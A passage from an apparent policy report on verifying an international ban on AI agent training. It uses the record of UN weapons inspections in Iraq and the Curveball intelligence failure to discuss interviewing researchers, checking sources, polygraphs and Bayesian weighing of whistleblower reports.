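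The measures that need consent are easiest to obtain during treaty negotiations, before any signatory has a project to protect. A state that accepted them and later refused to let a named engineer attend a meeting would at least have broken a specific promise. The treaty could make such a refusal grounds for a challenge inspection, without first requiring proof of a hidden project.

If a state never agrees, former staff are probably the best source. Engineers who went abroad early to avoid the travel limits could say who had worked on agents, which colleagues had since dropped out of contact, and where they had last worked. A verification body could collect this without asking anyone to break a secrecy law if it asked only for names and places that were never secret. It should approach many former employees of many companies, so that no single interview gives the authorities a reason to question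 a particular family.

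## Interviewing scientists, from Iraq's weapons programmes to AI laboratories

Interviews let a verification body choose whom to question and what to ask, so it can reach staff who would never have come forward through a reporting channel. United Nations inspectors interviewed Iraqi weapons scientists on a large scale from 1991 to 1998 and again in the months before the American-led invasion of March 2003. They helped to expose weapons programmes that Iraq had denied. But after Iraq had destroyed its weapons, the interviews failed to convince inspectors that the weapons were gone.

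### Breaking false accounts

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons. Minders from the Iraqi security services watched the inspectors and the Iraqis they questioned. A former inspector wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Iraqis' lives were at risk if they made a mistake.

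Until 1995 Iraq denied that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. In the *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks* of 1998, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reminded Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, that Aziz had said he had personally ordered the denials. A scientist who told the truth would therefore have contradicted one of the most powerful men in the country.

Iraq also coached witnesses. It claimed to have secretly destroyed some missile launchers in July 1991 at a place called Bismayah. Butler (1998) recounts in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* that Iraqi officials took UNSCOM's experts to the spot, which the experts marked with crosses so that they could find it in aerial photographs. The photographs from July 1991 showed no destruction there, and Iraq changed the date to October. For six years, until August 1997, Iraq had coached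 the staff whom UNSCOM interviewed to support the false date, so their agreement showed only that they had received the same instructions. The inspectors exposed the story by getting officials to name an exact place and date before those officials knew what the photographs showed.

Some false accounts were much weaker. When inspectors found pieces of warheads at a site Iraq had not declared, Iraqi officials said that a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later they admitted that Iraq had destroyed warheads at the site.

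Records outside Iraq were harder to hide. UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, reports in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that more than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 foreign bank branches had contributed to Iraq's weapons programmes. A government told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported large amounts of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence of these purchases, and on 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme, though not to having filled any weapons.

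Interviews worked best in combination with other evidence. UNSCOM used purchase records, suppliers, Iraqi documents, defectors and chemical samples to expose Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX. Interviews with scientists helped identify gaps in what Iraq had declared.

UNMOVIC criticised the inspectors' own interviewing technique. They often asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer, but rarely got one. Some recordings were unintelligible, and interviewers who compared notes found they had understood the same conversation very differently. Second translations of documents also often differed from the first.

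### What Hussein Kamel told the inspectors

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995. On 20 August, before inspectors had questioned him, Iraq led an UNSCOM team to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family, where the team found more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents and other material, according to the IAEA. Iraq presumably expected him to reveal what it had been hiding.

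UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, met Kamel in Amman two days later, with one colleague from UNSCOM, one from the IAEA and an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995) records a conversation of about three hours. Kamel described work on anthrax, VX and centrifuges for enriching uranium. When asked whether any biological weapons or agents remained, he said none did. He also said that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself and that Iraq had destroyed all its missiles.

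Kamel said that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and that a security force was hiding two launchers alongside computer disks about the nuclear programme. He called in a major, who confirmed that two moulds had been on his own farm until 1992 but knew nothing about the launchers. The inspectors also showed Kamel a document supposedly addressed to him, which both he and the IAEA's representative judged to be a forgery.

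His account had weaknesses. He first said Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspectors arrived, then said it had done so before, and he could not remember the details. As a former head of the programmes, he had reason to play down his part in hiding them. He also wanted to oppose Saddam's government, but that gave him no motive to claim the weapons were gone.

President George W. Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, cited Kamel to make the case against Iraq, according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*. They used his defection as evidence of Iraqi deception but left out his statement that the weapons had been destroyed. That statement became widely known only when *Newsweek* reported it just before the invasion. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* notes that Kamel could no longer clarify it, since he had died violently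 soon after returning to Iraq in 1996.

### Private interviews under Resolution 1441

The Security Council tried to stop Iraq from using minders in Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. Paragraph 5 required Iraq to give inspectors immediate, unrestricted and private access to anyone they wished to interview, in the manner and place of their choice. The inspectors alone could decide whether Iraqi officials attended. They could also hold interviews abroad and help interviewees and their families leave Iraq.

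The paragraph bound the Iraqi government, but it could not make a frightened scientist accept a private interview. By 28 January 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and held none, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003). UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* gives the number as 13. One man came to a hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness. In February a missile expert objected to the way UNMOVIC wanted to conduct the interview, and a biologist objected to both that and the location (UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through*, 2003).

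The IAEA did somewhat better. Iraq gave it a list of 430 key technical staff from the former nuclear programme, and it interviewed 17 people at places it chose. According to the agency's account, quoted in Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, the scientists at first refused to meet without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for a tape recording. Only two spoke in private without a recording. The IAEA still found most of the interviews very helpful.

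On 7 March UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that 10 of the 38 people it had asked to interview privately had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. By then Iraq seemed to be encouraging scientists not to ask for minders or tapes. The resolution had not changed, so the rise in acceptances suggests that the scientists were responding to their government's wishes.

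A witness or a tape would have helped scientists prove that they had said nothing disloyal. Choosing a private interview could look suspicious when it was optional. Blix thought scientists might face less pressure in interviews abroad and planned to request some, but the inspectors left on 18 March before holding any. The promise to bring out families also had limits, because a scientist who left with a spouse and children might still have had parents and siblings in Iraq.

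### When the denials were true

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team with British and Australian members, searched for weapons and questioned many of the scientists again, some of them in custody. The table compares what Iraq and its scientists claimed before the war with the conclusions in the group's 2004 report.

| Claim before the war | The group's conclusion |
|---|---|
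| Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 | True, apart from some old, abandoned munitions |
| It had no nuclear weapons programme | True since 1991, though a scientist had kept centrifuge parts and plans |
| It had destroyed its biological weapons | Apparently true, but scientists had hidden where they disposed of some agent |
| Its new missiles were lawful | False, as UNMOVIC had already found for one type |

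The scientist in the second row was Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge work and buried the material in his garden. He could truthfully say that the programme had ended, but not that he had kept nothing. The scientists in the third row had reportedly dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger if he found out. Inspectors had noticed that Iraq's figures did not add up, but the lie concealed how the anthrax had been destroyed, not a remaining weapon.

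Some prewar evidence supported the denials. According to a United Nations (2003) summary of UNMOVIC's work, excavations showed that Iraq had destroyed many of the biological bombs it claimed to have destroyed. The digs could not show how much agent Iraq had originally made, so the list of unresolved questions did not get shorter. UNMOVIC later judged that most of what Iraq declared after 1995 had been accurate.

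Inspectors had good reasons for doubt. By Butler's account, Iraq had obtained ingredients for 200 tonnes of VX but admitted to making only 3.9, and had imported enough yeast extract to make three or four times as much anthrax as it declared. It had destroyed weapons secretly and said it had kept no record. Some of the people now denying that Iraq had banned weapons had worked in the programmes and helped to hide them. Kamel said the chemical engineer Amir al-Saadi was directly involved in the biological work. Al-Saadi (1998), in *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, maintained that Iraq had decided in 1995 to hand over the material it had kept. When he surrendered to American forces in April 2003, he correctly repeated that Iraq had no banned weapons.

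Denials like his could not have changed many minds. If an inspector thinks a programme is as likely to exist as not, and 95 per cent of scientists would deny a real one, a single denial lowers the estimated probability from 50 to 49 per cent. Ten independent denials would lower it to 37 per cent, but if the scientists had been coached, ten denials might be no more informative than one.

AI companies could avoid Iraq's problem by keeping a record when they end a project. If an agreement bans agent training, inspectors should be present when a company ends its training projects, record where the staff and chips go, and keep hashes of the logs and task lists. An engineer who says two years later that a project ended could then point to records that inspectors can check.

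### Choosing the researchers and the room

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews to be effective and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews would be, because that depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. The record in Iraq gives more support to Baker and colleagues when inspectors have only interviews, and to Scher and Thiergart when inspectors also have records that the witnesses can't alter.

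The verification body should choose the interviewees itself. It could start with the payroll, the authors of training code, published contributor lists and contractors' names. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* mentions that inspectors found a payroll ledger for about 20,000 people in a nuclear programme that Iraq was denying. At an AI company, the best candidates would be cluster engineers, people who left recently and insiders likely to know about covert work.

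It should also pick some people at random. If ten of a company's 300 technical staff know about a covert project, a random sample of 30 has about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 about a 90 per cent chance. Random selection also protects people whom inspectors have a reason to question, because colleagues can't tell whether someone was chosen at random.

Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee an interview, to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility but also lets representatives of the inspected state attend and object to questions. This may be acceptable when inspectors ask a plant manager about a pipe, but it would put a researcher who knows about a secret state project in the same position as the Iraqis. An observer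 from a neutral country could guard against misconduct while frightening the researcher less.

Everyone the body selects should have to be interviewed in private, with no official present and no recording made for the government, so that no one has to explain why they chose privacy. Researchers could still consult an independent lawyer, but not one their employer chose. The interviews could take place in the building that Baker and colleagues propose near the workplace. For a suspected state project, inspectors should invite a whole group of researchers and their families abroad, so that nobody stands out.

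Inspectors also need an accurate record of what people say, but a government could demand a tape. Two note-takers could instead read their notes back to the researcher at the end of the interview and correct them. The interview team should include someone who has trained AI models and an interpreter who knows the subject. Chinese has more than one term for an AI agent, and one of them can also mean a proxy server or a sales representative, so both sides should agree on a glossary beforehand.

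### Questions about agent training

Useful questions are about work the person did and would easily remember. Each should have an answer that inspectors can check. The table gives example questions for staff who work on a declared coding assistant.

| Question | Whom to ask | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which training tasks did you write between March and May? | Environment builder | Change history of the task files |
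| What did the model have to do to get full marks on the last one? | Environment builder | Test code for that task |
| Did anyone tell you the tasks were only for testing? Who, and when? | Environment builder | Messages and the list of tasks used in training |
| What subjects did the attempts you marked cover? | Data contractor | Marking instructions and invoices |
| Did any attempt use more than 50 tool calls? | Data contractor | Logs of the model's attempts |
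| Which project used these chips in the second week of April? | Cluster engineer | Job scheduler and billing records |
| Who moved to another team this year, and what do they work on now? | Manager | Staff records and access permissions |

Inspectors should interview several people about the same events on a single day, so that the interviewees have less time to agree on a story. To get past rehearsed answers, inspectors could ask about the order of events or who attended a meeting. If three people use the same unusual phrase to explain the accounting tasks, they may have learned it from a script.

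The interviewer should hear the interviewee's full account before showing the records. Iraq repeatedly revised its declarations to fit whatever inspectors had found, and an employer could do the same. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues, police recruits trained to hold back evidence until a suspect had given a full account judged correctly whether the suspect was lying 85 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for untrained recruits. The suspects were students in a mock theft, so professionals defending a state secret would probably be harder to catch.

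Suppose the builder from the earlier example says that they finished the accounting tasks on 12 March, and that a manager called them tests. The cluster engineer, interviewed separately, remembers a large run that began on 15 March. The scheduler log confirms the date, and access records show that the run read the folder containing the tasks. The inspector would then ask the manager what happened to the tasks after 12 March, before mentioning the folder. If the manager says that nobody used them in training, the inspector can demand the configuration file.

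Inspectors should also look for records that the employer does not control. Companies that sell training environments, supply data contractors or rent out chips could provide them, as foreign suppliers did in Iraq. Published papers also help, since a company that described 100,000 training environments in a technical report would struggle to deny building them.

A mismatch is a reason to ask more questions, but only some point to a violation. People forget dates, and failed runs may explain a gap in the chip records. Similarly, the gap in Iraq's VX figures did not mean that it had hidden VX. The body should let people correct an earlier answer without penalty, since some will have concealed a mistake or a broken company rule. It should call for an inspection when separate witnesses and a record contradict the employer on a point that matters to the agreement, such as whether a list of tasks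 went into training.

### Protecting trade secrets

None of the questions in the table requires a researcher to reveal how a training method works. The agreed limits on what staff may disclose, described earlier, should also cover reward formulas and unpublished results. Where an exact number would help a competitor, a researcher could choose a range, such as fewer than 10 tool calls, 10 to 50, or more than 50. If answering a permitted question would reveal a secret, inspectors could check the answer on the company's premises and take away only the conclusion.

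If the employer objects to a question, a neutral technical reviewer should decide whether the question is necessary. The employer should not learn whom inspectors intended to ask, because it could otherwise use its objections to work out what the inspectors suspect.

Researchers and governments must also trust the interviewers. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff, and Iraq complained that the commission was collecting intelligence for hostile purposes. UNMOVIC hired nearly all its staff directly to avoid that suspicion. An AI verification body should also hire its staff directly, and should bar interviewers from working for AI developers for a few years after they leave.

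### Polygraphs and other lie detectors

Scher suggests adding polygraphs to interviews with researchers and officials, although he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. A polygraph records changes in breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions, and fear of being disbelieved can cause the same changes as lying.

The US National Research Council reviewed 57 polygraph studies in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) and judged them generally of low quality. It found that tests about a specific event, on people untrained in beating them, could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. It expected screening, where examiners ask about unknown past acts, to be less accurate.

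The Council gave the example of testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A threshold that caught eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A threshold set to fail fewer people would cut the false alarms to about 40 but let eight of the spies pass. At the first threshold, testing the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would flag about 800 innocent people, along with eight insiders if ten of the staff knew about a covert project. Testing 30 people from a suspected project, ten of whom knew about it, would flag eight insiders and about three others.

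Even those figures hold only if nobody has practised beating the test. The Council thought people could learn to do so, and a state could train its researchers in it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow.

Later research has not changed this assessment much. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar concluded in a 2019 review that the Council's criticisms still held. Software that judges written statements has shown some promise. In a 2024 study by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a language model identified false statements about people's weekend plans with about 67 per cent accuracy, while people did no better than chance. The model's accuracy is far too low to justify accusing anyone, and statements about weekend plans are a poor model for a rehearsed denial.

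The concealed information test avoids some of these problems because it tests for recognition instead of lying. An examiner reads out several possible project names, only one real, and looks for a stronger reaction to the real one. But the inspectors must already know a detail that innocent staff do not, and a project name may be common knowledge within a company.

A verification body could use a test of either kind to decide whom to interview again. It shouldn't treat a failed test as evidence of a violation, or a passed one as proof of compliance. It also shouldn't penalise researchers who refuse a test, since someone telling the truth has good reason to fear a false result.

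## Testing whether a source is telling the truth

One of the defectors whose claims supported the case for invading Iraq had passed a polygraph. He said that Iraq had decided to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons, which seemed to confirm a much longer account from another Iraqi, code-named Curveball. Both accounts were false. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the failure in 2004, and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined it in more depth in 2005. Their findings show in unusual detail how intelligence agencies can come to believe a source who is lying.

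### How Curveball's story became evidence

Curveball was Rafid Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. From early 2000 he told German intelligence officers that Iraq had built germ factories on trailers to evade inspectors. He said one began production in 1997, and that he was present in 1998 when an accident at a production site killed 12 workers. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, he appeared when spy agencies were desperate for new sources because UN inspectors had left Iraq.

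The Germans would not let the CIA question him. They said he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English. They passed their notes to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies by September 2001. The DIA's collectors thought their job was to pass on the reports and leave analysts to decide whether he was credible. But analysts could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically plausible, so nobody checked whether he had held the job he described. The Senate committee called this a serious lapse.

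Curveball's story may also have changed as it passed from German to American intelligence. Five senior German intelligence officials told the journalists Drogin and Goetz that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. That is hard to reconcile with the accident in the American reports. The Germans had a reason to shift the blame, but an agency that sees only another service's summaries can't tell which version the source gave.

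American officials received several warnings before the war.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department official met Curveball, who spoke excellent English and seemed hung over | CIA weapons analysts heard about it but still believed him |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | The CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies |
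| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took | Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service said he behaved like a typical fabricator | Analysts kept their confidence, and that service still believed much of his story |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official said privately that he might be a fabricator | The official warned that his service would deny this if asked |

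In December 2002 a CIA officer who dealt with German intelligence argued with a weapons analyst about whether to rely on Curveball, an Iraqi defector. The officer said that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his information had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful after winning the right to stay in Germany. The analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. The officer objected that the confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to the place he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the expert on the case.

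On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ factories. According to the National Security Archive, his claims about Iraq's biological weapons relied mainly on Curveball. Nobody had told Powell about the doubts. A CIA division chief said he had warned the agency's director and deputy director, but both denied it. UN inspectors searched the site three days after the speech and found the wall.

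The story collapsed only after the invasion, when CIA analysts in Iraq interviewed Curveball's former supervisors and relatives. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The people he named as the programme's designers had never heard of him. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004, when he could not explain the wall, and it withdrew his reports that May. CIA managers had been slow to accept the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlights the commission's account of two CIA analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" when they questioned his reliability.

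The CIA thought al-Janabi had lied to secure permanent asylum. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had invented the story, and said he did it to help bring down Saddam Hussein. He may have had both motives, in which case giving him asylum early would have removed only one reason to lie.

### Sources from the Iraqi National Congress

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), a group of exiles led by Ahmad Chalabi, wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. Some officials suspected that it had coached Curveball, but the investigations found no connection. Two of the sources it did supply contributed false information to the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, according to *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* (Kerr, 2006).

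One was Harith, the Iraqi major who passed the polygraph. A foreign service had judged him unreliable in December 2001, two months before the DIA questioned him. In May 2002 the DIA warned other agencies that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it. Analysts were using the report again by July. It went into the October estimate and Powell's speech, and President Bush cited it in his State of the Union address, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended the meetings to prepare Powell's speech, but did not realise the information came from Harith.

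The second source described a new building that was supposedly part of a revived nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign of nuclear work there. The CIA and DIA concluded that the source had never visited the building, and some officials thought someone else had told him about it.

A third man was easier to expose. According to *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019), he claimed to be a nuclear engineer but could not discuss advanced mathematics and described reactors that do not exist. When a question flustered him, he went to the bathroom and came back remembering something new. Interviewers caught him at once because they knew the subject and could question him in person.

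Other INC sources were useful. One carefully separated what he knew from what he guessed, but analysts then circulated their own extrapolations as if he had said them. The group's information on Saddam's security services proved largely accurate, and its reports helped American forces avoid bombing hospitals.

Reviewers disagreed about the INC as a whole. Senator Jay Rockefeller told the Senate that the committee's investigation found the INC had tried to influence American policy with false information from defectors (Congressional Record, 2006). *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief* (Mazzetti, 2006) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, disavowed the conclusions about the INC. Orton, who defends the group, quotes a finding that its sources did not lie on purpose, but the passage seems to come from senators who dissented. The presidential commission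 thought the INC's effect on the estimate was negligible. The INC could have tried to mislead the agencies and still made little difference, because they relied so heavily on Curveball.

### Five checks

A verification body could make the same mistakes with a report about an AI project. The table lists five checks, what each would have shown about Curveball, and how the body could apply it to the builder of training environments from the earlier example.

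| Check | Curveball | The builder |
|---|---|---|
| Access | His employer had dismissed him in 1995 | Did they work on this project when they say they did? |
| Track record | Images contradicted his description of the site | Have their smaller claims proved right? |
| Motive | He wanted asylum and Saddam's removal | What do they gain if officials believe them? |
| Independent confirmation | Three other sources gave one report each, and all three proved unreliable | Does anything that did not come from them support the claim? |
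| Inside knowledge | Much of what analysts could confirm was already public | Do they know things that an outsider could not? |

The best first check is whether the source had the access they claim, because it takes little effort and can settle the matter. A few conversations with former colleagues would have discredited Curveball's story, though the CIA could hardly have held them in Baghdad before the war. A verification body could compare the builder's account with published papers, conference lists and the memories of former employees. It shouldn't ask the company, which would then know who had talked.

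A source's access alone doesn't prove the claim. Curveball had worked at the site he described, so each correct detail about it made the false part of his account more believable. The builder could likewise give the right project name, office and manager while lying about the accounting tasks. Officials therefore need to confirm the violation itself, not just these details.

Motive is the weakest of the five checks because almost every source has one. Vladimir Pasechnik was worried about retirement, and Hussein Kamel wanted to oppose his father-in-law. An award, like asylum, can give someone a reason to invent a report. The body could weaken that incentive by offering temporary protection to anyone with a plausible account, regardless of how alarming the claims are. It should also watch for the pattern the CIA officer noticed in Curveball, whose information improved while he needed help and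 stopped afterwards.

These checks don't work if the people applying them have already made up their minds. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of more deception. A CIA memorandum cited years of fruitless searches for the trailers as an indication that they were "well hidden". If both finding a trailer and failing to find one count as evidence for the programme, no search can disprove it. Before checking a report, officials should write down what they would expect to see if it were false. Someone who did not recruit the source should then argue against the report.

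### How much one report should change an estimate

Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that a country has a covert AI project. They then receive a report that is three times as likely if the project exists as if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest with odds. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19, and the report multiplies them by three:

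1/19 × 3 = 3/19

Odds of 3 to 19 are a chance of 3/22, or about 14 per cent. A second report of the same quality from an independent source raises the odds to 9 to 19, a chance of about 32 per cent. A third raises the chance to 59 per cent and a fourth to 81 per cent.

A second report from the same origin adds no evidence. If the builder tells a friend, and the friend tells the verification body, the chance stays at 14 per cent. Curveball's almost 100 reports should have counted as one source, but the October 2002 estimate attributed its judgement on mobile factories to multiple sources, which hid how much the judgement depended on him.

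Officials often can't be sure whether two reports share an origin. Suppose an independent source would report with a probability of 30 per cent if the project exists and 10 per cent if it does not, and there is an even chance that the second report merely repeats the first. A repeat is certain to agree whether or not the project exists, so the second report is 65 per cent likely if the project exists and 55 per cent likely if it does not, a ratio of about 1.2. It raises the chance that the project exists from 14 to 16 per cent, while a report known to be independent would raise it to 32. Officials should therefore ask every source how they learned each fact and whom they have told.

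The ratio of three is only an illustration. A vague suspicion that a company is training agents might have a ratio close to one, because lawful coding work can raise the same suspicion. If the builder described accounting tasks that the company had never registered, the ratio might be much higher. With a ratio of 19, one report would raise the chance from 5 to 50 per cent.

Evidence against a project should lower the estimate by the same rule. If officials put the chance of a project at 32 per cent and an inspection then finds nothing, the chance falls to about 12 per cent, assuming the inspection would find a real project 70 per cent of the time. Analysts who apply the rule consistently can't treat an empty site as proof that a project is well hidden.

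### Forged files and vague memories

Curveball persuaded analysts partly because his reports were detailed. Detail is much weaker evidence in AI cases, because most of the documents that would prove a violation are plain text. Anyone can type a list of training tasks that includes accounting, and a language model could write thousands of lines of matching logs within minutes. A forger could also copy the style of a real company's code from its public releases.

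A truthful employee may have much less to show than a forger. Someone who reports from memory, to avoid leaving traces, may not remember file names or dates. The data contractor from the earlier example couldn't name the company. If officials rank reports by how complete they look, they could put a forger ahead of both.

Officials should rank documents by how hard they would be to fake. If developers have to deposit a hash of each training configuration, officials can check whether a leaked file's hash matches a deposited one. A match would show that the file is genuine. A mismatch would prove little, because a developer would not deposit the hash of a covert project's configuration, and changing a single character in a file changes its hash.

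Records held by other organisations are the next best check. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring. If the builder says that a large run began in mid-March, a cloud provider's bills showing that the company rented extra chips that week would be separate evidence of the run, though the run could still be lawful.

Unrehearsed questions, like those suggested for interviews, can also test a vague report. A real builder should be able to say what usually made the accounting tests fail, who reviewed their work and how long a task took to write. Officials could ask again some weeks later, because invented answers are hard to keep consistent. Real memories normally vary a little, so a word-for-word repeat is more suspicious than small differences.

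### The Pangu allegations

The 2025 allegations that a Huawei team had passed off Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models as its own show how these checks work on a real report. A self-described Huawei employee posted them anonymously on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

A different kind of evidence supported part of the claim. A research group called HonestAGI had compared the parameters of Huawei's Pangu Pro model, which the company had just released, with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It found a correlation of 0.927. According to AIWI, comparisons between similar models usually give no more than 0.7. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had not trained the model independently. Huawei's laboratory denied building Pangu Pro by further training another company's model, and said that referring to open-source code was common practice.

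The post shows a fair amount of inside knowledge. It names internal teams, including the accused Small Model Lab, and gives the sizes of two models that another team trained from scratch (135 billion and 718 billion parameters). But employees of a rival or a supplier might have known some of this, and outsiders cannot check the writer's job. The writer's resentment of the Small Model Lab could be a reason to exaggerate as well as to speak out.

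The confirmation is weaker than it looks because HonestAGI's analysis was already public when the post appeared, so the writer could have built the Qwen allegation around it. The DeepSeek allegation would be a better test of the writer because it goes beyond what HonestAGI had found. Outsiders could run the same comparison on the 718-billion-parameter model if they had its weights. The correlation is also indirect evidence, because nobody has established how often it would be that high for two unrelated models with similar designs. The copying of Qwen therefore seems plausible but unproven, and the only evidence that DeepSeek was copied is one anonymous person's claim.

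A verification body with access to Huawei's records could probably settle whether its model was copied from Qwen. Developers save copies of a model as they train it. A model trained from scratch starts from random numbers, so its first saved copies should look like noise, while a model copied from Qwen would resemble it from the start. Inspectors could also repeat a short stretch of the training to check that one saved copy leads to the next. A hidden agent project would be harder to test this way, because the records would have to show what the model was learning to do as well as where it came from.

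### Planted sources and true ones turned away

Some false sources work for a government. A government could send a fake whistleblower to trigger inspections of a rival's laboratories. A violator could send one to lead inspectors to an innocent site and use up part of the year's quota of challenge inspections. The violator could also let officials discover the deception, so that they distrust the next person who comes forward.

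Planted reports make every report less informative. In the earlier example, an independent source reports with a probability of 30 per cent if there is a project and 10 per cent if there is not. If somebody also plants a false report 10 per cent of the time, the chance of receiving at least one report becomes 37 per cent with a project and 19 per cent without. The ratio of these chances falls from three to about two, and a report raises the probability of a project to 9 per cent instead of 14.

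One way to spot a plant is to consider how much the information harms the government it came from. A genuine defector usually reveals something that the government badly wanted to keep secret, as Pasechnik did, while a plant tends to reveal facts that officials already know or can't check. This test is imperfect, because a government may give up a real secret to build trust in its agent.

Honest people can also report projects that do not exist. Scher proposes sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit for a covert project to see who accepts. An engineer who refused and reported the approach would be honestly reporting a fake project. Whoever runs the stings would have to tell the verification body's intake office about them, or the office could end up investigating a sting as if it were a real project.

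Too much suspicion can also do harm. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964. Another defector had warned the CIA that Moscow would send impostors, and the agency locked Nosenko up for more than three years before concluding that he was genuine. In 1992 Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist, took copies of secret files to an American embassy in the Baltic states. The officers there doubted him, partly because anyone could have faked the copies. The British accepted him, and his notes exposed Soviet agents in several countries. Orton describes a smaller case from July 2001, when the CIA declined to take in a senior Iraqi diplomat because it thought he was unlikely to know much, even though it had very few sources in Iraq at the time.

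Officials should decide how readily to act by comparing the harm of missing a covert project with the harm of acting on a false claim. If inspectors act whenever there is a 14 per cent chance of a project, they will find nothing about six times for every time they find one, even if they never miss a real project. An inspection is therefore worth making if overlooking a project would be more than about six times as bad as wasting an inspection. Starting a war requires much stronger evidence. UN inspectors needed one visit to find the wall that contradicted Curveball's claim, but they made that visit after Powell had already presented the claim as fact.

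A source like Ken Alibek can be reliable about the agency he ran and wrong about Iraq, so officials should judge each claim separately. If they decide that a source is a fabricator, they should attach a warning to every report from that source and to every assessment that relied on one. If they merely doubt a report, they should keep it on file with their reasons, because a second, unconnected person may name the same project a year later. Officials who had thrown the first report away would then put the chance that the project exists at 14 per cent when it should be 32.
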